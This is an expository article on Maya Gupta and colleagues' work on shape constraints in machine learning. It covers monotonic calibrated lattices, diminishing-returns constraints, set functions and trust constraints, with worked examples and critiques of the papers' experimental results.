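# Maya Gupta's work on shape constraints beyond monotonicity

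## What a shape constraint is and how a lattice model obeys one

In machine learning, a shape constraint is a property that a function must have over its whole input range, whatever the data distribution. The best-known is monotonicity, which means that raising one input while the others stay fixed never lowers the output (or, if decreasing, never raises it). For instance, a model of house prices should not predict a lower price because a house is larger. From 2015 on, Maya Gupta and various colleagues at Google built models that can guarantee such properties, first monotonicity and then, in three papers from 2018 to 2020, a wider range of shapes.

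Ordinary training gives no such guarantee, even on easy problems. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, used the records of 27,234 American law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from two inputs, undergraduate grades (GPA) and the score on the law school admission test (LSAT). They trained a two-layer neural network on 19,064 of these records. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, the network predicted a better chance of passing for a GPA of 2.7 than for a 3.5. Among students with a GPA of 2.5, it predicted a better chance for an LSAT score of 10 than for a 15. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, had the same fault.

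The cause is mostly a shortage of examples. Narayan and Zhao point out in *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* that nearly all the students in the data have two high scores, so for other students a flexible model's predictions follow a handful of cases. Clean data can produce the same result. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a 2.7, which would make that grade look oddly predictive.

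You couldn't tell any of this from the test accuracy. The neural network scored 94.89%, the trees 94.80%, and a model that Wang and Gupta had constrained to be monotonic in both inputs 94.97%. The test set held a fifth of the records, so the constrained model classified about four more students correctly than the neural network did. The constraint didn't reduce accuracy here, but a difference that small isn't evidence that it improved the predictions.

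### What the guarantee covers

Write f(x, z) for the model's output, where z is the input in question and x stands for all the others. The function is monotonically increasing in z if

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0.

This means that the slope of f in z is never negative wherever that slope exists. A flat function also satisfies the constraint, so it does not guarantee that z affects the output.

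The guarantee is also *ceteris paribus*. It holds when one input changes and all others stay fixed, so it may not hold for group averages. A model that is monotonic in GPA can still give high-GPA students a lower average score than low-GPA students if the high-GPA group has worse LSAT scores. Wang and Gupta identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox. They prove a weaker guarantee for models with non-negative scores, which is that the reversal stays within a factor that depends on how differently the two groups are spread over the other inputs. They add that an unconstrained input can stand in for a constrained one if the two are highly correlated.

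A shape constraint refers only to the function, so a model that satisfies it will still satisfy it on new data. Many other requirements depend on the data. Gupta, Louidor and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*, give the example of wanting one input to matter more than another. One could require the output to vary more when the first input runs over its observed values, with all other inputs at their averages, than when the second does. That may be a useful check, but a model could pass it on one year's applicants and fail it on the next year's, because the variance depends on the sample as well as the function. A common measure of feature importance, the accuracy a model loses when its designer leaves an input out, also depends on the sample.

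### Calibrators and lattices

It is hard to check a property at every point of an arbitrary nonlinear function. Gupta's group used functions whose parameters are themselves outputs of the function, so they could check a property of the whole surface by checking only the parameters.

The simplest building block is the calibrator, a learned piecewise linear function that transforms one input before the model combines inputs. The designer fixes a set of positions along the input's scale, called knots, often at quantiles of the training data. Training then sets the output value at each knot, and straight lines join them. Between neighbouring knots k and k′ with values v and v′, the calibrator is

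c(x) = (1 − t)·v + t·v′, where t = (x − k)/(k′ − k).

Suppose the GPA calibrator has knots at 2, 3 and 4 with values 0, 0.6 and 1. A GPA of 3.5 becomes 0.8, and a GPA of 2.7 becomes 0.42. The line never falls as long as no value is lower than the one before it, which takes two comparisons to check here. Because the knots are fixed during training, these comparisons are linear inequalities in the values.

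One could stop there and add up the calibrators, one per input. The result is a generalized additive model, and it is what Wang and Gupta used for their constrained bar-exam predictor, with 20 knots per input. But in a sum, a better GPA adds the same amount whatever the LSAT score. To let inputs interact, the group used a lattice: a learned table of output values on a grid of inputs, interpolated between the grid points. The smallest lattice with two inputs has four entries. With invented numbers, for GPA and LSAT after both have passed through calibrators that end at 0 and 1:

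| | Lowest LSAT | Highest LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest GPA | θ₀₀ = 0.2 | θ₀₁ = 0.6 |
| Highest GPA | θ₁₀ = 0.5 | θ₁₁ = 1.0 |

Bilinear interpolation fills in the rest. With x₁ for calibrated GPA and x₂ for calibrated LSAT,

f(x₁, x₂) = θ₀₀(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + θ₁₀x₁(1 − x₂) + θ₀₁(1 − x₁)x₂ + θ₁₁x₁x₂.

The four weights always add up to one, and each grows as the input moves towards its corner. For a student with a GPA of 3.5 (x₁ = 0.8) and a middling LSAT score (x₂ = 0.5), the weights are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, and the model's score is 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.68. With a GPA of 2.7 and the same LSAT score, the model's score is about 0.55.

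This two-layer model, in which calibrators feed a lattice, is called a calibrated lattice. In *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2016) trained the two layers together and found that calibrators greatly reduce the number of parameters needed. They tested this on a task with five inputs, scoring how well an advertisement matches a search query. A calibrated lattice with two grid points per input used 57 parameters and reached 78.7% accuracy. The best lattice without calibrators had four grid points per input, used 1,024 parameters and reached 78.4%. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

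### Why comparing neighbours is enough

The slope of the lattice above in the GPA direction is

(1 − x₂)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + x₂(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁).

This is a weighted average of two differences, 0.3 along the low-LSAT edge of the table and 0.4 along the high-LSAT edge. If neither difference is negative, their weighted average can't be negative either. The converse also holds, because the slope equals the first difference at x₂ = 0 and the second at x₂ = 1. So the four-entry lattice is monotonic in GPA if and only if θ₁₀ ≥ θ₀₀ and θ₁₁ ≥ θ₀₁. Lowering θ₁₁ to 0.55 would violate the second inequality, and better grades would then count against students with top LSAT scores.

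Gupta and colleagues proved that, for any number of inputs, a lattice rises in a given direction exactly when its table values rise between neighbours in that direction. For D monotonic inputs with two grid points each, this gives D·2^(D−1) inequalities, each involving only two parameters. The conditions are this simple because the parameters are the table values themselves. With two inputs, the same surface can also be written as a polynomial, a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₁x₂, but the obvious rule of keeping every coefficient positive then excludes some monotonic functions, and checking monotonicity exactly can be computationally hard for polynomials in general.

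The weakness of a lattice is its size, because a table over D inputs has at least 2^D entries, which is 65,536 for 16 inputs and more than a million for 20. *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices* (Canini, Cotter and colleagues, 2016) replaced the one large table with an ensemble, a weighted sum of small lattices that each use a few of the inputs, and applied it to problems with as many as 54 inputs. The sum is monotonic in an input if every small lattice is and no weight is negative. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so enforcing it rules out some monotonic functions that the ensemble could otherwise represent. If two inputs never share a small lattice, the ensemble can only add their effects and cannot represent an interaction between them, so the paper includes an algorithm that looks for pairs with strong interactions and groups them together.

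Stacking monotonic layers preserves monotonicity, because an increasing function of an increasing function is also increasing. A higher GPA gives a higher calibrated GPA, which gives a higher lattice output. *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) extends this to deeper models that alternate calibrators, ensembles of lattices and linear layers. If any input to a component is monotonic, the next layer must treat that component's output as monotonic too. In a test of classifying user intent, with training data from the United States and test data from 20 other countries, the two best designs reached about 72.5% accuracy, against 72.0% for a single layer of calibrators and an ensemble of lattices. Every model in that comparison was monotonic, so the half-point gain came from depth, not the constraint. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of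 non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) applies the design to forecasts of whole probability distributions.

An older route to monotonic models is a neural network with non-negative weights. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. If the weights are non-negative and the activation function never decreases, the output never falls when an input rises. Narayan and Zhao object that in a fully connected network, guaranteeing this for even one input forces all the hidden weights to be non-negative, which wastes much of the network's flexibility. The common ReLU activation, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, adds another restriction because it is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is a ReLU applied to a convex function, so the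 entire network is convex however deep it is. It therefore could not reproduce the GPA calibrator above, whose slope drops from 0.6 to 0.4 at a GPA of 3.

This limit comes more from the standard activations than from neural networks themselves. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes how Runje and Shankaranarayana modified the activation functions in 2023 so that networks with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotonic function.

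### Training under inequalities

Training adjusts the parameters to minimise the error on the examples, for instance the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared gap between prediction and label. A shape-constrained model's final parameters must also satisfy all the inequalities. With a lattice alone and a standard error measure, this problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. Learning the calibrators at the same time makes the problem non-convex, though Gupta and colleagues report sensible solutions in practice.

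The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples to compute which way to adjust the parameters, takes a step and repeats. A step may violate an inequality, so projection moves the parameters to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. For example, if a step leaves two neighbouring values at 0.60 and 0.55 when the second should be at least as high as the first, the projection sets both to 0.575. But each table value appears in several inequalities, and fixing one can violate another. TensorFlow Lattice, the group's open-source library, therefore uses Dykstra's algorithm, which projects exactly onto one subset of the inequalities after another.

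Large tables have many inequalities to satisfy. A lattice with 16 monotonic inputs has 524,288, and in 2016 Gupta's team found a full projection after every step impractical, so they mostly used an approximate projection that required less computation. *A Light Touch for Heavily Constrained SGD* (2015), by Cotter and colleagues, skips projection during training. It adds a penalty for a random sample of the constraints at each step and gradually learns which ones the parameters are likely to violate. A single full projection at the end guarantees that all the constraints are met. Canini and colleagues used this method for problems with about 100,000 constraints.

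The constraints also help accuracy on some problems but not others. When Gupta and colleagues removed the monotonicity constraints from a model that decides whether two listings describe the same business, trained on 8,000 examples, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.4%, a small but statistically significant loss. In a credit-default experiment by Wang and Gupta with 24 inputs, adding six constraints lowered test accuracy from 82.02% to 80.86%. They attributed the drop to chance because accuracy on the training data hardly changed. They may be right, but the gap is about 70 people out of 6,000, which is large for two models evaluated on the same test set.

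The library still works but shows some signs of age. The official tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, includes output from a run on 6 March 2026, but it switches to Keras 2, an older version of the framework's programming interface, if Keras 3 is installed.

### The three papers

Wang and Gupta use shape constraints partly to make models behave sensibly on unfamiliar data, where training examples offer little guidance. They also argue, on policy and ethical grounds, that some rules, such as never penalising a person for a good attribute, should hold in every individual case and not just on average.

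Monotonicity covers only some of what people know about how an output should respond to its inputs, and the three later papers extend the same method to other kinds of knowledge. *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization* (Gupta, Bahri and colleagues, NeurIPS 2018) adds concavity and convexity, which govern how the effect of a single input tapers off or builds up. *Shape Constraints for Set Functions* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, ICML 2019) handles inputs that are collections of varying size, such as all the reviews of a restaurant, and adds constraints on how much a model should rely on one input given another. *Multidimensional Shape Constraints* (ICML 2020) adds dominance of one input over another and unimodality, among other relations. Gupta is the only author common to all three papers. Andrew Cotter worked on the first two, and Erez Louidor and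 Taman Narayan worked on the last two.

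## Diminishing and accelerating returns in a single input

Monotonicity fixes the direction of a response but not its shape. A model that predicts how much a renter will like an apartment could be monotonic in floor area and still have nearly all of the increase in its score fall between 90 and 100 square metres. In their 2018 paper, Gupta and colleagues aimed to rule out such curves. With everything else the same, they expect a renter to strongly prefer 60 square metres to 50, but to care less about the difference between 90 and 100. Similarly, each extra cashier shortens a trip to the grocery shop, but by less than the one before.

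A function has diminishing returns in an input if it is increasing and concave (its slope never rises) or decreasing and convex (its slope never falls). For example, liking for an apartment is increasing and concave in its size. Shopping time is decreasing and convex in the number of cashiers, because its slope is steeply negative at first and rises towards zero. A function has accelerating returns if it is increasing and convex or decreasing and concave. Adam Smith attributed accelerating returns to specialised labour and economies of scale. A straight line meets both definitions, since neither requires the slope to change.

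### From the calibrator to the whole model

A calibrator with knots k₁ < k₂ < … < k_K and values v₁, …, v_K is increasing, as before, if vᵢ ≥ vᵢ₋₁ for every i after the first. It is concave if

(vᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ₋₂)/(kᵢ₋₁ − kᵢ₋₂) ≥ (vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁)/(kᵢ − kᵢ₋₁) for i = 3, …, K.

A calibrator with knots at 0, 10, 20 and 40 and values of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 has diminishing returns, because its values rise while its slopes fall from 0.05 to 0.03 to 0.01. If training lowered the 0.8 to 0.6, the values would still rise, but the slopes would be 0.05, 0.01 and 0.02, and the increase over the last segment would violate the constraint. With the other values unchanged, the value at 20 must be at least two thirds, which is the height at 20 of the straight line joining the points at 10 and 40.

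The slope inequalities are also linear, but each involves three neighbouring values, while a monotonicity inequality involves two. A calibrator has so few slope inequalities that Gupta and colleagues could project exactly onto all of them after every batch of 1,000 examples.

A lattice with two grid points per input and multilinear interpolation preserves the calibrator's curvature. If the other inputs stay fixed, the output is a straight line in the calibrated value:

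f = A + B·c(x),

where A is the output at c(x) = 0 and B is the rise from there to c(x) = 1. Monotonicity of the lattice makes B ≥ 0, so every slope of c gets the same non-negative multiplier and a falling sequence of slopes stays falling. The GPA calibrator in the bar-exam example happened to be concave, with slopes of 0.6 and 0.4. For a middling LSAT score, A is 0.4 and B is 0.35, so a grade point adds 0.21 to the score between 2 and 3 but only 0.14 between 3 and 4. A negative B would turn the curve upside down and make it convex.

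The calibrator doesn't have to be monotonic, so a designer can require only concavity, which allows a response that rises and then falls. In a single lattice, the other inputs can only shift and stretch the calibrator's fixed curve. In an ensemble of small lattices, they can also change the curve's shape, because each lattice has its own calibrators. The response stays concave because a sum of concave functions is concave.

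The guarantee does not fully extend beyond the specified input range. The model clips an input outside that range to the nearest edge, so the function is flat there. The slope drops to zero at the maximum, which is consistent with diminishing returns, but it rises from zero at the minimum, which makes the curve convex there. Diminishing returns therefore hold only above the minimum, and accelerating returns only below the maximum.

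Simplex interpolation, a faster alternative, needs extra constraints on the table values to ensure diminishing returns. It divides the lattice into pieces and makes the surface linear on each, so with two inputs, the slope in calibrated GPA changes where calibrated GPA overtakes calibrated LSAT. In the earlier table, the slope would fall from 0.4 to 0.3, which is consistent with diminishing returns. If those two differences were swapped, the slope would rise from 0.3 to 0.4, and even a straight-line calibrator would produce a convex response.

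### One input at a time, or all together

These constraints apply to one input while the others are held fixed (*ceteris paribus*), so they don't cover what happens when two inputs rise together. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a party's success from the numbers of guests and bottles of wine. A lattice can guarantee diminishing returns in guests for any fixed number of bottles, and in bottles for any fixed number of guests, without guaranteeing them when the party grows by one guest and one bottle at a time.

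The function f = ab illustrates the gap. It is linear in a for any fixed b and linear in b for any fixed a, so it satisfies both constraints for positive inputs. But when a = b = t, it equals t², which is convex. Ten guests with ten bottles would score 100, and twenty guests with twenty bottles would score 400.

Joint concavity means concavity along every straight line through the input space, which rules this function out. Gupta and colleagues found it harder to judge when a real problem warrants so strong a requirement. Some problems do, such as when an economist wants a model in which doubling a farm's land, labour and fertiliser at most doubles its rice crop. Constraints on one input at a time can't ensure that.

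The rival model in the 2018 paper, a shape-constrained neural network (SCNN), imposes the joint version. It extends the input convex neural network that Amos, Xu and Kolter published in 2017. The SCNN uses a side effect that limits older monotonic networks: non-negative weights and ReLU activations force the output to be convex.

The constrained inputs also feed directly into each layer. An input whose effect should be convex and increasing enters with non-negative weights, while one whose effect need only be convex can enter with weights of either sign. Unconstrained inputs pass through separate layers, whose outputs adjust the weights on the other inputs. The designer replaces ReLU(x) with −ReLU(−x) to impose concavity instead of convexity.

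That choice of activation applies to the whole network, so the SCNN can't be convex in one input and concave in another. It also can't make an input monotonic without making it convex or concave as well. The lattice models allow any mixture of these constraints.

### Five experiments

Gupta and colleagues compared the models on five regression problems. They used validation data to choose settings such as the number of layers or knots, then retrained each model once with those settings and measured its MSE on the test set. The table includes an unconstrained neural network, the SCNN with the most constraints, an ensemble of small lattices on random subsets of the inputs, and a calibrated linear model, which is a weighted sum of calibrators. For the last two, the arrow points from the error without the curvature constraints to the error with them.

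| Problem (inputs) | Training / test examples | Neural network | SCNN | Lattice ensemble | Calibrated linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car sales (1) | 109 / 32 | 10,931 | 10,590 | – | 10,727 → 10,593 |
| Puzzle sales (3) | 156 / 200 | 5,652 | 6,927 | 8,838 → 8,315 | 8,270 → 8,189 |
| Domain pricing (18) | 1,522 / 217 | 2.00 | 0.00219 | 0.1109 → 0.1078 | 0.1150 → 0.1120 |
| Wine ratings (61) | 84,642 / 24,185 | 4.79 | 6.21 | 4.85 → 4.83 | 5.10 → 5.10 |
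| Query matching (15), a tenth of the data | about 128,000 / 366,440 | 0.668 | 0.680 | 0.662 → 0.661 | 0.710 → 0.702 |
| Query matching (15), all data | 1,282,532 / 366,440 | 0.656 | 0.667 | 0.654 → 0.654 | 0.701 → 0.722 |

The car models predict monthly sales from price, and their errors differ by about 3%. Every test error is more than four times its validation error, so a few unusual cars among the 32 probably dominate the result. The constraint's clearer benefit is a smooth curve that is easy to summarize. More expensive cars sell less, but a given price difference matters less at higher prices.

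The puzzle experiment comes closest to the conditions where the constraints should help most. The task is to predict six months of jigsaw sales from a puzzle's average star rating, its number of Amazon reviews and their average length. Business experts expected a positive effect from the rating and diminishing returns from the other two. The test was also non-IID: the data was split by date and new puzzles kept arriving, so the test data had a different distribution than the training data. The curvature constraints lowered the lattice ensemble's error by 6%. But the unconstrained network's error was about a third lower than that of the fully constrained ensemble, so using a lattice model lost more accuracy here than the constraints recovered. The SCNN did better than the lattices, though it had to leave the star rating unconstrained.

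For domain pricing, the models predict what share of people would call a web address "premium", and experts believed that this share should be concave but not monotonic in the length of the name. The two neural network results are close to meaningless, because when Gupta and colleagues retrained each network 100 times, the unconstrained network's error was as high as 2.00 only six times, and the SCNN's was as low as 0.00219 only five times. The lattice models' gains of about 3% are more believable, but the test set has only 217 names.

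On wine ratings, the constraint on price made almost no difference because the calibrators learned the expected shape without it, as one would hope with 84,642 training examples and a correct constraint.

Query matching is the largest test, and its results are the hardest to interpret. The models predict how well people will rate a search result, from 0 to 4. On the full data, requiring concavity in the most important input raised the calibrated linear model's error from 0.701 to 0.722, although Gupta and colleagues conclude that the curvature constraints either reduced the error or left it unchanged on IID test sets. With 366,440 test examples, a gap of this size is unlikely to come from the choice of test set. Yet the same constrained model reached 0.702 with a tenth of the data. More data shouldn't make a model worse, so the higher error looks more like a failure of training than a wrong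 constraint. The lattice ensemble's error also rose, from 0.639 to 0.654, when its lattices were constrained to be monotonic. Gupta and colleagues suggest a different cause here, that obeying the constraints in sparse regions left less flexibility for the dense ones.

The lattice models' test error varied far less between retrainings. Over five retrainings on a tenth of the query data, the standard deviation of the test MSE was 0.002 for the lattice ensembles, 0.047 and 0.084 for two versions of the SCNN, and 1.69 for the unconstrained network. Typical errors were about 0.67, so a standard deviation of 1.69 means that at least one run had a much larger error. The curvature constraints can't explain much of the difference, since the SCNNs had them too and varied more than twenty times as much as the lattices.

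### Accuracy, interpretability and control

The NeurIPS reviewers were broadly favourable, but one called the improvement in performance "minor or negligible" and saw less evidence of a benefit on problems with more inputs. The same reviewer objected to the claim of interpretability, because a plotted calibrator is easy to read but doesn't show how inputs interact deeper in the model, and whoever imposed the constraint already knows that the curve obeys it. The reviewer wanted a user study or a more modest claim. The published paper keeps the claim and reports no user study.

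Another reviewer argued that choosing between convex and concave, or increasing and decreasing, is a form of tuning. In the published introduction, Gupta and colleagues concede that someone must decide whether to apply each constraint, though they still promise "tuning-free regularization" in the abstract. The query experiment supports the reviewer, because the data informed the choice of constraint. Gupta and colleagues chose concavity after seeing noisy diminishing returns in the curve an unconstrained model had learned.

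Their better argument is that constraints give them control over the model's behaviour. They report that constrained models are much easier to debug, and they accept slightly lower average accuracy in exchange for sensible behaviour throughout the input space, because a live system receives queries that differ from its training data. Even the reviewer who doubted the interpretability claim agreed that control can be worth some accuracy. Unlike the claim about debugging, the guarantee of sensible behaviour doesn't rest on the team's own experience.

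### Guarantees and penalties

A designer can also keep an ordinary neural network and penalise it for having the wrong shape. *PenDer* (Akhil Gupta, Marla and colleagues, 2021), which is separate from Maya Gupta's work, computes the network's slope or curvature at each training example and adds a penalty wherever the sign is wrong. An augmented Lagrangian method increases the penalty for persistent violations during training. The network can be convex in one input, concave in another and merely increasing in a third, which isn't possible with the SCNN. But the penalty applies only at the training examples, so it doesn't guarantee the shape between them.

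On eBay data, where a used car's price should fall with mileage at a diminishing rate, PenDer's average error was $1,982, compared with $2,080 for a lattice model and $1,941 for an unconstrained network. In predicting whether airline passengers would buy an extra, PenDer reached 66.39% accuracy, compared with 64.28% for the lattice and 66.55% for the unconstrained network. The tradeoff for PenDer's accuracy was an imperfect shape, since for about 2% of the test passengers the predicted curve bent the wrong way somewhere on the grid of prices.

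Akhil Gupta and colleagues also found that their lattice models hardly responded to the constrained input. In predicting law school admissions, the lattice's curve was flat in the LSAT score, which satisfies monotonicity but defeats its purpose. PenDer's curve rose, though both models had 74.87% accuracy. A calibrated lattice can represent a rising curve, and the 2018 puzzle and car models learned sloping ones. Flatness therefore isn't inherent in the method, but anyone who uses a lattice should check for it.

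Their objection about size is weaker. They calculate that ten inputs with 20 keypoints each would need a table of about 10 trillion entries, which is true of a lattice with 20 grid points per input. But in the 2018 design, the 20 keypoints belong to the calibrators, and a lattice over ten inputs has 1,024 entries.

A more recent experiment shows how often penalties fail to enforce a shape constraint. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) tried to fit an increasing function to 100 noisy observations, repeated the training 100 times for each method and checked for violations at 10,000 points. A simple penalty produced a fully monotonic function in 2 runs, and an augmented Lagrangian did so in 73. A network that is monotonic by design succeeded in all 100, with a lower error than either. A penalty is zero wherever the curve already has the right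 shape, so further fitting can make the curve violate the constraint again.

The violations were tiny. In an average run of the simple penalty method, the worst slope was about −0.0003. That would hardly matter in a sales forecast, but in option pricing even a slight violation can imply a riskless profit. Wiedemann and colleagues propose adding a second network, whose outputs can't be negative, to supply a target for the first network's slope or curvature. This method succeeded in all 100 monotonic runs but failed to ensure convexity in any run with four or five inputs. The researchers still recommend a built-in guarantee wherever one exists.

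### Monotone and concave models in 2025 and 2026

Neural networks can now be monotonic without being convex or concave. The modified activations of 2023 are one way to do this. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) credits Sartor and colleagues with another, a 2025 design that can approximate any monotonic function with ordinary unbounded activations. The design's layers alternate between an activation such as ReLU and its reflection, so a convex bend in one layer can offset a concave bend in the next.

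Combining constraints remains harder. In *Debiased Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and Fang (2026) estimated the average effect of a treatment, using the 2025 design for monotonicity and a separate one for concavity. In 5,000 simulated samples of 1,000 people each, the estimates generally became more precise as they constrained more of the 40 inputs, up to 20, while bias stayed small. The true function was both increasing and concave in those 20 inputs, but they tested the two properties separately. They write that much work remains on architectures for joint constraints.

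The SCNN's method is enough when every constrained input should bend the same way. *Shape-aware deep learning for models of production* (Wei, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses non-negative weights and concave activations to estimate how much farms or firms can produce from their inputs. In a simulation with two inputs and 200 observations, its relative error was 0.347, compared with 0.404 and 0.431 for ordinary networks and 0.312 for a formula of the correct form. However, it fits the logarithm of output to the logarithms of the inputs, and concavity in logarithms does not guarantee diminishing returns in ordinary units. For example, output equal to the square of an input has accelerating returns, but it satisfies the constraint because it is a straight line in logarithms.

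In some physics problems, theory determines the curvature. In *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025), a fluid's internal energy must increase with entropy, decrease with volume and be convex in both, which amounts to accelerating returns in entropy and diminishing returns in volume. The material models in *Mixture of Polyconvex Neural Potentials for Parametric Hyperelasticity* (2026) must also be both convex and monotonic. *CC-AOS* (2026) addresses when to stop paying for further observations. The exact solution is non-decreasing and concave in the cost of each observation, and the network builds in that shape by ending in a smoothed minimum of straight lines. Simple problems may not need a network. *ZEBRA* (2026) divides a budget among the phases of a language-model pipeline by giving each phase a quality curve a(1 − e^(−bx)), which is increasing and concave in the spending x when a and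 b are positive.

In marketing, the right curvature is less certain. A coupon may have little effect until it is large enough to notice, then a strong effect that gradually weakens, and a concavity constraint would misrepresent the first part of that curve. *Enhancing Monotonic Modeling with Spatio-Temporal Adaptive Awareness in Diverse Marketing* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore guarantees only that a bigger incentive never lowers the predicted chance of an order on Alibaba's food-delivery service. The model learns the mix of convexity and concavity from data, separately for different times and places. Advertising models commonly assume diminishing returns to budget, but according to *R&F-Inventory* (2026), existing public datasets had no budget dimension, so researchers could not use them to test such curves.

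## Trust constraints and functions that take a set of inputs

The models so far take a fixed list of inputs, but one restaurant may have three reviews and another three hundred, and the order of the reviews doesn't matter. Each review has features, such as a star rating and some measure of the reviewer's credibility. A designer could average the ratings and feed the average to an ordinary model, but then a first-time reviewer would have as much influence as an experienced one. With a weighted average, someone would have to choose the weights. In their 2019 paper, Cotter and colleagues showed how to learn the whole combination from data and still guarantee, as a weighted average does, that a higher rating never lowers the result and that a rating with more weight counts for more.

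### Monotonic functions of a set

A function of a variable-size, unordered collection of feature vectors is a set function. For a restaurant x with M reviews, where x_m holds the features of review m, it has the form

f(x) = ρ( (φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(x_M)) / M ).

The function φ turns each review into K numbers, the model averages these over all the reviews, and ρ turns the K averages into one prediction. Zaheer and colleagues showed in 2017 that this form can represent every valid set function of such data. They used neural networks for φ and ρ and named the design deep sets. Cotter and colleagues instead used calibrated lattices, added another calibrator on the output, and trained all the layers together.

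The geometric mean needs only K = 1, because φ can take the logarithm of each rating and ρ can be the exponential function. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) point out in *Interpretable Set Functions*, an earlier version of the work, that a weighted average needs K = 2. One output of φ is the rating times its weight, the other is the weight, and ρ divides the average of the first by the average of the second.

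A set function f is monotonically increasing in the star rating if raising any one review's rating, with everything else fixed, never lowers f. As with any stack of monotonic layers, this holds if φ's outputs never fall as the rating rises and ρ never falls as any output that depends on the rating rises.

Mathematicians also use "monotone set function" to mean something different, a function whose value never falls when an element is added to the set. *Monotone and Separable Set Functions* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way for search problems, such as finding every product that has all the features a customer wants. A sum of non-negative scores has this property, but an average of star ratings doesn't, because a new one-star review can lower it. Raising an existing rating never lowers the average. A restaurant's score should also be able to fall when a bad review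 arrives, so Cotter and colleagues guarantee monotonicity in each element's features, not in the set itself.

The difference matters even when the model takes the number of reviews as an input and is increasing in it. A new review changes the average as well as the count, so it can still lower the prediction. The constraint does guarantee that duplicating every review never lowers the prediction, because only the count changes.

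### Edgeworth and trapezoid constraints

A trust constraint requires one input, a, to count for more when a second input, b, is higher, with all other inputs fixed. Here a is the rating and b is the confidence in the reviewer. Cotter and colleagues define two forms.

The Edgeworth constraint is named after the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, who defined complementary goods as ones that increase each other's marginal value. It requires that the effect of raising a grows, or stays equal, as b rises:

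f(a⁺, b⁺) − f(a⁻, b⁺) ≥ f(a⁺, b⁻) − f(a⁻, b⁻) whenever a⁺ > a⁻ and b⁺ > b⁻.

The trapezoid constraint concerns the interval of outputs that the model can reach by varying a. This interval must widen, or stay equal, at both ends as b rises. For a function that is continuous and increasing in a, this means

f(a_max, b⁺) ≥ f(a_max, b⁻) and f(a_min, b⁺) ≤ f(a_min, b⁻).

In other words, more confidence in a reviewer should make a five-star review more favourable and a one-star review more damaging.

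In a lattice with two grid points per input, both constraints reduce to inequalities between table entries. The table below has one column of scores for low confidence and two alternative columns for high confidence, one "widening" and one "rising".

| | Low confidence | High confidence (widening) | High confidence (rising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad rating | θ₀₀ = 0.4 | θ₀₁ = 0.1 | θ₀₁ = 0.5 |
| Good rating | θ₁₀ = 0.6 | θ₁₁ = 0.9 | θ₁₁ = 0.9 |

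The Edgeworth condition is θ₁₁ − θ₀₁ ≥ θ₁₀ − θ₀₀. The widening scores satisfy it because a good rating scores 0.8 higher than a bad one at high confidence and only 0.2 higher at low confidence. The rising scores also satisfy it, because the corresponding differences are 0.4 and 0.2.

The trapezoid conditions are θ₁₁ ≥ θ₁₀ and θ₀₁ ≤ θ₀₀. The widening scores satisfy both, but the rising scores violate the second, because a bad rating scores 0.4 if the reviewer is unknown and 0.5 if the reviewer is trusted. This increase makes no sense if b is the reviewer's credibility, but it could be right if b were the number of reviews, since popularity may be a good sign in itself.

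With more inputs, the conditions must hold at every combination of the other inputs' end values. A lattice with D inputs therefore needs 2^(D−2) Edgeworth inequalities with four entries each, or 2^(D−1) trapezoid inequalities with two entries each. As with monotonicity, these conditions are exact for a calibrated lattice if the calibrators for a and b are increasing.

A calibrated lattice of this kind that satisfies the trapezoid constraint also satisfies the Edgeworth constraint, because if the top of the interval doesn't fall and the bottom doesn't rise, the gap between them can't shrink. This implication can fail when other layers follow the lattice.

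### Why the deep models use trapezoid

Suppose a later layer caps every score at 0.6. The cap never reverses the order of two scores, so it preserves monotonicity. But at high confidence, a good rating now raises the score from 0.5 to only 0.6, instead of to 0.9. This increase of 0.1 is smaller than the increase of 0.2 at low confidence, which violates the Edgeworth constraint.

The widening scores become 0.1 and 0.6, which still satisfy the trapezoid constraint. They too violate the Edgeworth constraint, although you can't see this from the four corners alone. Raising the calibrated rating from 0.7 to 1 adds 0.06 at low confidence but nothing at high confidence, where the score has already reached the cap.

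The trapezoid constraint survives because it only compares pairs of outputs, and an increasing function never reverses their order. Edgeworth compares differences between outputs, which a later layer can stretch or shrink. For a smooth later layer g, the relevant derivative is

∂²g(f)/∂a∂b = g′(f)·∂²f/∂a∂b + g″(f)·(∂f/∂a)·(∂f/∂b).

If f satisfies Edgeworth and g is increasing, the first term can't be negative. The second can't be negative either if g is convex and f increases in both a and b. These are essentially the conditions that Cotter and colleagues give for Edgeworth in a multi-layer set function. They consider the requirement that f increase in b unreasonable for a measure of trust, since more confidence in a bad review should lower the score.

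The trapezoid conditions are much easier to meet. Every output of φ must satisfy the constraint, and ρ must be continuous and increasing in each output. Cotter and colleagues therefore used trapezoid constraints in all their trust experiments, though in 2020 Gupta and colleagues found Edgeworth constraints more useful for ensembles of calibrated lattices.

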